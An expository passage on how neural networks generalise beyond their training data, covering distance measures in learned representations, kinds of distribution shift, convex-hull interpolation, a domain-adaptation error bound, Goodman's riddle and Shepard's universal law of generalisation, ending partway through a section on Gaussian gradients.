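# Generalisation beyond the training distribution and the similarity geometry of learned representations

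## Learned representations and the distances between them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. A training procedure adjusts the numbers used in those operations until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Between input and output, the network produces lists of numbers, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. Inputs whose points lie close together tend to get similar outputs, so the distance between two points is a rough measure of how similarly the network treats the two inputs.

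Deployed networks constantly receive inputs that their training examples did not cover. A natural guess is that they do well on inputs near those examples and worse on inputs far away. Testing this guess takes care because "near" can mean several things.

### From an input to a point

A photograph enters the network as a list of pixel values. The first layer takes weighted sums of those values, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function (commonly one that sets negative results to zero) and outputs a new list. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's list, and some networks have more than a hundred layers. The list that a layer produces for an input is the input's *representation*, or *embedding*, at that layer. Each unit in the layer supplies one coordinate. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) applies the same idea to brains, with each neuron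 supplying one coordinate. The pattern of distances among the representations of a set of inputs is their representational geometry.

These spaces have many dimensions. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) extracted between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers per photograph from the last hidden layers of four image classifiers.

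A classifier does only a very simple computation after its last hidden layer. Let h(x) be that layer's representation of an image x. For each class c, the network has a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c. It computes the score w_c · h(x) + b_c and outputs the class with the highest score. All the complex computation happens in producing h(x), and two images with nearly the same h(x) must get nearly the same scores.

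A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. To get a single vector for the whole sentence, researchers usually average the token vectors or take the last one.

### How training moves the points

Training starts from random weights. It scores the network's outputs with a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Which inputs end up close together in the learned representation depends on the loss and the training examples.

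The standard examples for image classifiers come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in general use, which has 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs. The organisers gathered candidate photographs from search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended category.

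Training a classifier greatly changes the distances between its representations, even though the loss contains no term for distance. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three families of network on seven datasets, continuing after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images. In the last hidden layer, images of the same class moved closer to their class average. The class averages, measured from the overall mean, moved towards equal lengths and the widest equal angles possible. At the limit of this process, two terriers among ImageNet's 120 dog breeds would be as far apart as a terrier and a lorry. As networks approach that limit, the distances between classes reflect less of the similarity a person would see between them. Real networks don't reach the limit, and these measurements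 are of training images.

CLIP, a model from the company OpenAI, learns from captions instead of category labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Each training step optimised similarity directly, using a batch of 32,768 pairs to adjust both networks so that the direction of each image's vector moved closer to that of its own caption's vector and further from those of the other captions in the batch.

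OpenAI released CLIP without the image–text pairs it was trained on, which makes it hard to measure how far a test image lies from the training data. LAION's open datasets partly fill the gap. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) assembled 5.85 billion image–text pairs from a public web archive. The CLIP models they trained on a 400-million-pair subset matched or came close to OpenAI's. They kept an English pair only if an existing CLIP model gave the image and text a similarity of at least 0.28, so the contents of the dataset depend partly on a learned similarity. LAION (2024) has since released Re-LAION-5B, which removes known links to suspected child sexual abuse material.

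Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, mostly learn by predicting the next token of a text. After this long stage, called pre-training, developers often *fine-tune* the model, which means they continue training from the existing weights on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning can change both how a model answers questions and the geometry of its representations. Many of the models that search systems use to match texts by meaning are language models fine-tuned with a loss like CLIP's.

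### Two measures of distance

*Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between two vectors u and v, √Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)², where the sum runs over the coordinates. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between them, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u · v = Σuᵢvᵢ and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. If every vector has length one, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures give the same nearest neighbour, but when lengths differ they can give different ones.

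Suppose a layer has only two coordinates and maps three photographs to A = (1, 2), B = (3, 2) and C = (2, 4). Is B or C more like A?

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Nearer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.00 | 2.24 | B |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | C |
| Euclidean distance, second coordinate halved | 2.00 | 1.41 | C |
| Cosine similarity, third coordinate of 100 added to all three | 0.99980 | 0.99975 | B |

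C lies in the same direction as A but twice as far from the origin, so C is nearer to A by cosine similarity, while B is nearer by Euclidean distance. Halving the second coordinate reverses the Euclidean answer. That change need not affect the network's behaviour, because the next layer could double the matching weights to compensate. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine which of two points is nearer. In the last row, the extra coordinate is identical for all three photographs, but it pushes both cosines almost to 1 and reverses which point is nearer by cosine similarity.

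Something rather like the last row occurs in trained language models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four language models of the time, each with 768 coordinates per layer, and found that between one and five coordinates dominated cosine similarity in the later layers. In one layer of the model XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average similarity between random words. When they deleted one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained under 3% of the variance in the old ones, so largely different word pairs now counted as similar. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions. Standardising every coordinate (subtracting its mean, then dividing by its standard deviation) brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments about words.

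Newer models differ widely in this respect. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that oversized coordinates substantially inflated the apparent similarity between languages in two of Google's Gemma 3 models. The researchers set these coordinates to zero before computing any cosines.

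Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how much the choice of similarity measure matters by running 19 measures on 19 text models and checking each against reference labels for pairs of sentences. In ten models, the variance was spread fairly evenly over many directions, and the best alternative beat cosine similarity by a negligible 0.001 in rank correlation. In the other nine, a few directions held much of the variance, and the best alternative beat it by 0.055. Removing those directions restored most of cosine similarity's lost performance. Most of the models fine-tuned for comparing texts were in the first group, so cosine similarity is a reasonable default for them. Using it with a plain language model needs justification.

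The layer matters too, and no general rule exists for picking it. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks that use text embeddings. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) collects similar findings for image and video models. But when Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared image networks with human similarity judgments in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, the top layers matched those judgments better than earlier ones. A claim that two inputs are close "in the network" is incomplete unless it names the layer, the measure and any rescaling.

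### The training distribution

The *training distribution* is the probabilistic process that produced the training examples. For ImageNet, that process includes the search queries, the websites, the years when people uploaded the photographs and the rule for counting the workers' votes. Nobody can write this distribution as a formula, but the idea is precise enough to define *generalisation*, which in its basic sense means good performance on new examples from the same distribution.

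*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formulation. For a trained classifier f and a distribution D, the quantity of interest is L_D(f), the probability that f misclassifies a new image drawn from D. Since D is unknown, researchers estimate this probability by the error rate on a test set, a sample from D kept out of training. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point on either side of the estimate.

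Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best dropped from about 83% to 72%. A decade of tuning models to the old test set probably doesn't explain the drop, because the most accurate models, generally later ones with more opportunity for such tuning, lost less than the others. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original accuracies by including only the easiest candidates. Small differences in how people select photographs produced a different distribution, even with the same categories and the same source.

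### Asking people what is similar

Comparing a network's distances with human judgments requires a way of collecting the judgments, and two procedures are common.

In *pairwise rating*, people see two items and rate their similarity with a number. Peterson and colleagues showed online participants pairs of photographs from a single domain, such as animals or furniture, and asked for a rating from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Each domain had 120 photographs, which make 7,140 pairs, and each pair received ten ratings. Averaging the ratings for each pair gives a table of similarities directly. The drawbacks are that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and that one person may give a 6 to the same degree of similarity that another rates 8.

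The *odd-one-out task* measures similarity without a numerical scale. People see three items and choose the one least like the other two. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, most would choose the candelabra, making the cat and dog the most similar pair. The third item provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk are the most similar pair when the third item is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. Averaging over many third items gives a similarity that depends less on any one context.

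The largest collection of this kind uses THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people, covering a small fraction of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets. Because these choices don't directly give a similarity for every pair, researchers fit a statistical model that assigns each object a vector so that the vectors predict the choices. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes one such method, VICE.

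People also disagree with one another, which limits any single set of predictions to about 68% accuracy on these choices, compared with 33% for guessing. When the same person saw a triplet again shortly afterwards, the corresponding limit was 86%, so a good part of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people rather than carelessness.

Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the same test to networks. They computed the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs at a chosen layer, then counted how often the item left out of the most similar pair was the one the person had picked. A score of 60% is not far below the ceiling.

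Psychologists can also use human responses to infer a *psychological space*, in which items are closer together the more readily people treat them alike. Learned and psychological spaces together raise three questions. How do networks behave on inputs unlike their training data? Does their generalisation weaken with distance, steeply at first and then more gently, as the psychologist Roger Shepard claimed it does in people and animals? (The answer may differ between a network's accuracy and the spread of a newly trained behaviour.) And where do the learned distances differ from human judgments of similarity?

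## What counts as outside the training distribution

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training examples. Taken literally, that describes almost everything a deployed network receives. It even describes the photographs in Recht and colleagues' recreation of the ImageNet test set, which differed from the originals only in small details of how people selected them. Researchers usually use the term more narrowly, but not all in the same way.

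Suppose a network trained on photographs of dogs and other everyday things is shown a pencil sketch of a dog. The term "out-of-distribution" can refer to at least four kinds of change, and whether the sketch qualifies depends on which one is meant.

### Four changes, tested on a sketch of a dog

Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of the test inputs.

The training distribution P and the test distribution Q may differ only in how often each input appears. *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Mohri, calls this sample bias. Each input has the same right answer under both distributions, and P can produce every input that Q can. An example is a training set in which one image in a hundred is a drawing, followed by a test set of only drawings. In principle, giving the training drawings more weight can correct for the difference.

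Reweighting is useless when P could never have produced the input, as with a colour photograph given to a network trained only on images from a black-and-white camera. A sketch of a dog is rare but possible under ImageNet's training distribution, because the training set already contains similar images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, used automatic classifiers to search it for "renditions", meaning sketches, paintings and other images with simplified or flat textures. They found that renditions make up about 1.2% of the set (roughly 15,000 images), or at least 0.4% (roughly 5,000) counting only the images on which the classifiers were very confident.

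A third possibility is a new *domain*, data from a particular source or in a particular style. If the training images were all photographs, sketches are a new domain. The boundary between domains is partly a human decision. Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote a handbook for labelling images by texture, with an "ambiguous" category for cases such as collages. About a quarter of a 200-million-image subset of LAION ended up in that category.

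Finally, the right answer may change while the input stays the same. Suppose the network now controls a pet door, and "dog" must mean that a live dog is outside. The correct response to the sketch is then "no dog". Tian (2024) calls this posterior drift in *Lecture 2*. Measuring how far the sketch lies from the training photographs could not reveal it.

A sketch of a unicorn raises another problem, because none of the network's categories is correct. Researchers who study how to detect unusual inputs call a new category a *semantic shift* and a new domain a *covariate shift*, and most of their methods and benchmarks concern semantic shift.

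### In-task but not in-distribution

Users mostly want to know whether the network can still perform its task on the data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, call data *in-task* when the network can, and tested whether distance in the learned space predicts this well.

In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on simulated radar images of ten classes of target, adding heavy random noise to every training image. They flagged a test image as an outlier if its distance to the nearest noisy reference image, measured in the last hidden layer, exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold so that about 1% of the reference images would exceed it.

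One copy, model A, flagged 66% of the clean simulated images as outliers, yet classified 98% of the flagged ones correctly. More than half of the clean images had been used in training with noise added, so what was unusual for this network was the absence of noise. On real radar images, the same model flagged only 30% as outliers but got just 69% right, so judging by outliers alone would have wrongly favoured the model's results on the real images.

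Within a dataset, distance from the training data helped to predict which images a model would classify correctly. Among the real images, model A classified 76% of the unflagged ones and 52% of the flagged ones correctly, and Rainey and colleagues found the same pattern in the other three copies they examined closely. Distance did not work for comparing one kind of image with another.

### Two kinds of contamination

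We can trust a test of generalisation to sketches only as far as we know what is in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguish two ways such a test can go wrong. *Sample contamination* means the training set contains copies or near-copies of the test items. *Domain contamination* means it contains other items in the style of the test, such as a sketch of a teapot when the test item is a sketch of a dog.

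Removing near-copies of test images from a training set can leave many images in the same style. The 200-million-image subset of LAION contains at least 16 million renditions. An earlier project cut the subset to 187 million images by deleting any that were highly similar to images in six standard test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 12 million, were still renditions. This matters for CLIP, whose accuracy on renditions fell noticeably when Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained it on natural images only.

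### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often say that neural networks cope with inputs that lie between their training examples (interpolation) but fail on inputs that lie beyond them (extrapolation). *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that, under a standard definition of "between", networks hardly ever interpolate.

The definition uses the *convex hull* of the training points x₁, …, x_N, which is the set of all weighted averages λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A network interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolates when the input lies outside.

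A point is outside the convex hull of the training data if it lies further out than every training point in at least one direction. A modest sample covers most directions in two dimensions, but in 100 dimensions there are far too many to cover. Most of the space is also near the edge, since the outer 5% of a 100-dimensional ball's radius holds 99.4% of its volume. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that data with many intrinsic dimensions require extrapolation even when the test items come from the training distribution.

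For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues give a threshold of N = 2^(d/2)/d samples. They write that, as d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the samples' convex hull tends to 1 above this threshold and to 0 below it. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion samples, nearly 2,000 times the number of images in LAION-5B.

The part of this claim about reaching 1 is wrong. The 1988 theorem behind it gives the chance that *no* point in a sample lies inside the hull of the others, not the chance that one new point lands inside. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020) give the relevant result in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* and credit it to Pivovarov. For a ball, the hull fills almost none of the volume until N reaches roughly d^(d/2), which is 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. For a cube, the threshold is about 2.139^d,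 or 10³³. These thresholds are limits for large d, so they are only rough guides at d = 100, but the correction strengthens the paper's conclusion because eleven trillion images would be far too few.

Real images behave in much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-number representations from a network trained on ImageNet, kept a random selection of the coordinates, and measured what share of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with 10 coordinates, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

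They concluded that being outside the hull can't be what makes a network fail, since networks do well on test images that are nearly all outside it. They called for better geometrical definitions of interpolation and extrapolation, ones that do track performance.

### Is the hull the right notion of "between"?

The pixel-by-pixel average of two training photographs lies inside the convex hull of the training data, but it is a double exposure, and it would be odd to call that a typical photograph.

 

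Meanwhile an ordinary new photograph lies outside. The hull treats straight-line mixtures as the things in between, and natural images don't mix that way.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) developed this into the main objection, which is that whether a point is inside the hull depends on the coordinates. For example, two units might respond to an object's position along a line, each with a bell-shaped curve, e^(−(x−c)²/2), one centred on c = 0 and the other on c = 1. If the training examples are at positions 0 and 1, a test example at 0.5 is between them and so inside the hull. In the space of the two units' responses, the training points are (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1), and the test point is (0.88, 0.88). The hull is now the line segment between the training points, which passes through (0.80, 0.80), so the test point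 is outside it even though the object's position is the same.

Bonnasse-Gahot then trained small networks on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, and compressed their 128-number representations with an autoencoder, a second network that passes its input through a narrow layer and reconstructs it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In those compressed spaces, nearly all test images lay inside the training hull.

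Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies inside the convex hull of the others, and used eight popular methods to reduce them to two dimensions. In the resulting pictures, the corners appeared to lie between one another, so compression can create interpolation that wasn't there before. Whether a point lies inside the hull therefore seems to depend more on how the data are described than on the data themselves, and neither side can settle the matter by choosing its preferred coordinates.

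Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful result is that distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly much better than hull membership did. The comparison used 16 compressed dimensions, which put about half the test images inside the hull. Images far from any training example were prone to error even inside the hull, and close ones tended to be classified correctly even outside it. The exception, on some distance measures, was the weakest type of network on the colour photographs.

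A test point's distance from the convex hull of the training set may also be informative, even when knowing whether it lies inside the hull isn't. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation that image classifiers perform as "significant yet limited". *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) cites an experiment that identified more than 98.5% of handwritten digits using only each test image's distances to the hulls of the ten classes in a 100-dimensional space.

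*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides the region outside the convex hull in two. Allowing negative weights, while still requiring the weights to add up to 1, produces a larger set of weighted sums called the *affine hull*. The paper uses "extrapolation" for points outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, and *hyperpolation* for going beyond the affine hull. For example, each pixel in a black-and-white camera's images has equal red, green and blue values. Every weighted sum of those images has the same property, so a colour photograph requires hyperpolation.

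*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for certain classes of function, the penalty for stable extrapolation, relative to what is achievable on the training distribution, is smaller in high dimensions than in low ones. In one dimension, extrapolation slows improvement from an exponential rate to a much slower power law. In infinitely many dimensions, improvement follows a power law even on the training distribution, and extrapolation at worst lowers the power.

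### Distance between distributions

A different approach compares whole distributions instead of locating single points. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind, for classifiers that answer yes or no. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule giving the right answers. The source domain S supplies the training data and the target domain T is where the classifier will work. For every classifier h in a class H of possible classifiers,

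ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the classifier's error rates on the target and the source. The finite-sample version adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

The *divergence* d(S, T) measures how much source and target inputs differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½ d(S, T). Computing it requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues approximate a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the divergence.

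The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in H can achieve. If "dog" means a picture of a dog in one domain and a live dog in the other, no classifier can do well on both, so λ is large. Measuring λ requires target labels, which are usually missing. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it the "nonestimable term", and it appears in some form throughout this family of results.

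To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

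Suppose the source error is 5%, the largest gap in disagreement, ½ d(S, T), is 10 percentage points, and λ is 4%. The target error is then at most 19%. Now suppose the source is photographs and the target is sketches. If some pair of classifiers in H disagrees on every sketch and on no photograph, ½ d(S, T) equals 1 and the bound allows for an error of 100%, though the network might still recognise every sketch. A large divergence therefore removes the guarantee but does not predict failure, which fits what Rainey and colleagues saw with their clean radar images.

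The divergence also doesn't give the distance from one item to the training set. If S and T are identical, the divergence is zero, but a photograph of a very rare breed may still be far from every training image. A collection of sketches diverges sharply from ImageNet, but one of those sketches may have a close neighbour among ImageNet's few thousand renditions. Evidence that error grows with the divergence between datasets therefore isn't evidence that it grows with an item's distance from its nearest training example.

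### Why the data never settle the answer

Both approaches take some way of comparing inputs for granted. An argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why there is no avoiding this.

The lecture notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* describe someone who examines 1,000 emeralds, finds them all green, and concludes that all emeralds are green. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All 1,000 emeralds are also grue, so by the same reasoning all emeralds are grue and the next one will be blue. The evidence fits both generalisations equally well, but they contradict each other about every unobserved emerald.

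Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is contrived. Let *bleen* mean blue if observed before now and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if observed before now, and bleen otherwise", and could call "green" contrived for the same reason. Goodman's own reason for preferring "green" was that it is *entrenched*, meaning that people have a long record of using it in predictions.

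A network trained only on photographs could learn either of two rules for labelling dogs. One is to answer "dog" if the image depicts a dog. The other is to answer "dog" if the image is a photograph of a dog and "teapot" if it is a drawing of one. Both rules give the same answer for every photograph, so accuracy on photographs can't show which one the network has learned, however many photographs are used.

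W. V. Quine argued in his essay "Natural Kinds" that a standard of similarity is "in some sense innate" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Natural kind*). An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without such a "prior spacing of qualities", Quine argued, no creature could form a habit, because every new stimulus would be equally like and unlike the old ones.

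A network's architecture, starting weights, training procedure and any earlier learning make some ways of extending patterns from the training data to new inputs easier to reach than others. For example, a photograph of a dog shows both its outline and its fur, and a network could learn to rely on either. A pencil sketch keeps the outline but loses most of the fur.

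## The universal law of generalisation and the arguments for it

Psychologists can measure the kind of similarity standard that Quine attributed to animals. They train a response to one stimulus, present others, and plot how strongly the response carries over as the stimuli become less like the first. The resulting curve is called a *generalisation gradient*.

In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that these curves have the same shape for every kind of stimulus and every species. He called this the *universal law of generalisation*. In its simplest form it is

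g(d) = e^(−μd),

where g is the strength of generalisation, d is the distance between the trained item and the new one, and μ sets how fast the curve falls. Each extra unit of distance multiplies g by the same fraction, so the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. Mathematicians call this shape convex, though psychologists often write "concave" or "concave upward".

The law describes how far a response spreads from a trained item, not how often the response is right, so a learner could generalise exactly as Shepard predicted and still be wrong most of the time.

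### From confusions to a space

The law uses distance in a *psychological space*, which Shepard inferred from behaviour, rather than physical distance. Two lights whose wavelengths differ by ten nanometres can look almost identical in one part of the spectrum and clearly different in another.

Much of his data came from identification tasks, in which people learn a separate response for each of a small set of stimuli and then make mistakes. Let p_ij be the probability of giving item j's response to item i. Shepard's measure of generalisation, which *Universal law of generalization (1)* (2024), a set of reading notes on his paper, reproduces, is

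g_ij = √(p_ij p_ji / (p_ii p_jj)).

Suppose people learn a different button for each of several tones. When they hear tone A, they press A's button 70% of the time and B's 20%. When they hear tone B, they press B's button 80% of the time and A's 10%. Then g = √(0.2 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.8)) = 0.19.

*Multidimensional scaling*, which Shepard helped to develop, turns a table of such values into a map. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The generalized universal law of generalization*, describe the version he used, which keeps only the order of the values. A program places the items as points in a space with few dimensions and moves them until, as nearly as possible, the most confused pair is the closest together, the next most confused pair is the next closest, and so on. The researcher then plots g against the distances between the points.

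Shepard found roughly exponential curves for speech sounds, circle sizes and colours, with colour data from both people and pigeons. Confusions between Morse code signals showed a similar pattern, even under a scaling method that assumed much less about the space.

He also found that the right distance measure depends on the stimuli. Euclidean distance suits colours that vary in lightness and saturation, which people tend to see as a whole. *City-block* distance, the sum of the differences along each dimension, suits shapes that vary in size and orientation, which people can attend to separately.

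### Is the law circular?

Scaling puts two items close together because people confuse them, so it is true by construction that people confuse items that are close together. The law's content must lie in the shape of the curve and in the fact that the same shape recurs.

Scaling could also produce the shape of the gradient if it could stretch and shrink distances freely, but the small number of dimensions prevents this. Suppose three tones lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, so that the distances are 1, 1 and 2. Taking the square root of every distance would keep them in the same order and change the shape of the gradient. But 1, 1 and 1.41 are the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the tones would no longer fit on a line. Twenty items in two dimensions have 190 distances and only 40 coordinates, which leaves little freedom to distort the distances. Adding dimensions increases that freedom, and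 in 19 dimensions, 20 points at nearly equal distances can reproduce any ranking. The law is therefore a substantial claim only where a few dimensions are enough to fit the data.

An exponential also makes a prediction that is easy to check. If B lies between A and C on a line, the distances add, so the generalisation values multiply. If g is 0.6 between A and B and 0.5 between B and C, it must be 0.30 between A and C. A Gaussian curve, e^(−d²), would give 0.09.

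Another way to avoid the problem is to get the scale from a source other than the responses. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, Cheng (2000) trained bees to find a reward near a landmark, then tested them at other distances and directions from it. With scales derived from theory, the gradients followed Shepard's law on both dimensions.

### Tversky's objections

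In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that similarity doesn't behave like distance. The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, but confusions are often more common in one direction than the other. People generally mistake complex things for simple ones more often than the reverse. Chater and Vitányi give the example of people who remember a wobbly street plan as straight lines and right angles.

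Tests of the law can't detect this asymmetry, because Shepard's formula multiplies p_ij by p_ji and gives one value for both directions. In the example with the tones, people mistake A for B twice as often as B for A, but g is 0.19 in both directions. Tversky's evidence therefore doesn't contradict the law, but only because the law is limited to the symmetrical part of behaviour.

Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct route. Before the fall of communism, people judged Russia similar to Cuba and Cuba similar to Jamaica, but Russia very unlike Jamaica. If similarity is an exponential function of distance, the inequality requires the Russia–Jamaica similarity to be at least the product of the other two. If the other two are both 0.6, the Russia–Jamaica similarity must be at least 0.36.

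One possible reply is that nobody knows how a rating translates into distance, so the violation may disappear under another curve. A Gaussian, for instance, would allow a Russia–Jamaica similarity as low as 0.13, but switching to a Gaussian does little to defend an exponential law.

Chater and Vitányi prefer to say that people represent Cuba in two ways. They think of its politics when comparing it with Russia, and of its geography and culture when comparing it with Jamaica. There is then no violation, just as Warwick and Boston can both be near a Cambridge without being near each other. This seems right to the extent that context changes judgments, as the third item does in the odd-one-out task. But it means no single fixed map gives the distances for every comparison. Nosofsky (1988) builds this into a model of categorisation in which attention can change the distances between items.

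### Shepard's derivation

Shepard also argued that a sensible learner *should* generalise this way. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill. Which other berries should it avoid? Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, set out the reasoning, which rests on four premises:

1. Objects belong to natural kinds, and members of a kind share hidden properties, such as being poisonous.
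2. The objects that share the property fill a region of psychological space, the *consequential region*.
3. The animal knows that this region contains the berry it ate. It doesn't know the region's location, size or shape.
4. The animal estimates the chance that another berry is poisonous by averaging over all the regions that contain the first one.

In *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, Shepard (1994) defends the second premise as a fact about the environment. Objects of the same kind generally form a connected region in the space of possible objects, even though they differ in size, shape and colour. He expected evolution to have built this fact into animals, much as it built in the 24-hour day. Shepard and Kannappan add that natural selection would favour a space in which the regions aren't systematically stretched in any direction or at any location.

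In one dimension, suppose the trained item is at 0 and the new item is at distance x to its right. An interval of size s that contains 0 can have its left end anywhere from −s to 0, and all these positions are equally likely. The interval also contains x if its left end is at x − s or further right, which is a fraction (s − x)/s of the positions. So the probability that the interval contains the new item is 1 − x/s, or zero if x is greater than s.

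The size is unknown, so the animal must average over sizes. If it knows nothing about them except a typical scale, the least committal choice (the distribution with maximum entropy for a given mean) is μe^(−μs), whose mean is 1/μ. A large interval is more likely than a small one to contain the trained item by chance, in proportion to its size. Multiplying by s and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives μ²s·e^(−μs). The average is then

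g(x) = ∫ₓ^∞ (1 − x/s) μ²s·e^(−μs) ds = μ² ∫ₓ^∞ (s − x) e^(−μs) ds = e^(−μx).

The last step substitutes t = s − x, which takes a factor e^(−μx) outside the integral and leaves ∫₀^∞ t·e^(−μt) dt = 1/μ². The gradient is 0.37 at μx = 1 and 0.14 at μx = 2.

Different assumptions about size show which premise does the work. In each row of this table the average size, given that the interval contains the trained item, is 2:

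| Size of the interval | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 3, equally likely | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Any size, with density s·e^(−s) | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

When the animal knows the interval's size, uncertainty about location alone produces a straight line down to zero. Uncertainty about size makes the line bend, even if there are only two possible sizes. In general, if p(s) is the density of sizes given that the interval contains the trained item, differentiating the average gradient twice gives g″(x) = p(x)/x. A density is never negative, so the gradient is convex whatever the animal believes about sizes.

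The gradient is exactly exponential only for one particular distribution of sizes. Shepard and Kannappan write that the results depend "remarkably little" on the choice of distribution. This is true of the gradient's general shape, which is the part of the law that the derivation supports best.

The derivation also accounts for city-block distance. Suppose the region is a rectangle whose width and height are independent, each with the distribution above. The probability that it contains a point x across and y up is e^(−μx) × e^(−μy) = e^(−μ(x+y)), which depends only on the sum of the two differences, the city-block distance. Shepard obtained something close to Euclidean distance by assuming that a region wide in one dimension tends to be wide in the other.

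### Gaussian gradients and peak shift

Some generalisation gradients aren't exponential. Nosofsky found a Gaussian relation between similarity and distance in identification and categorisation data, and pointed out that this conflicts with Shepard's law. A Gaussian gradient falls slowly near the trained item before it steepens. Shepard's derivation gives only convex gradients, whatever the distribution of interval sizes, but e^(−x²) is concave wherever x is below about 0.71. The Gaussian results therefore contradict the derivation as well as the exponential formula.

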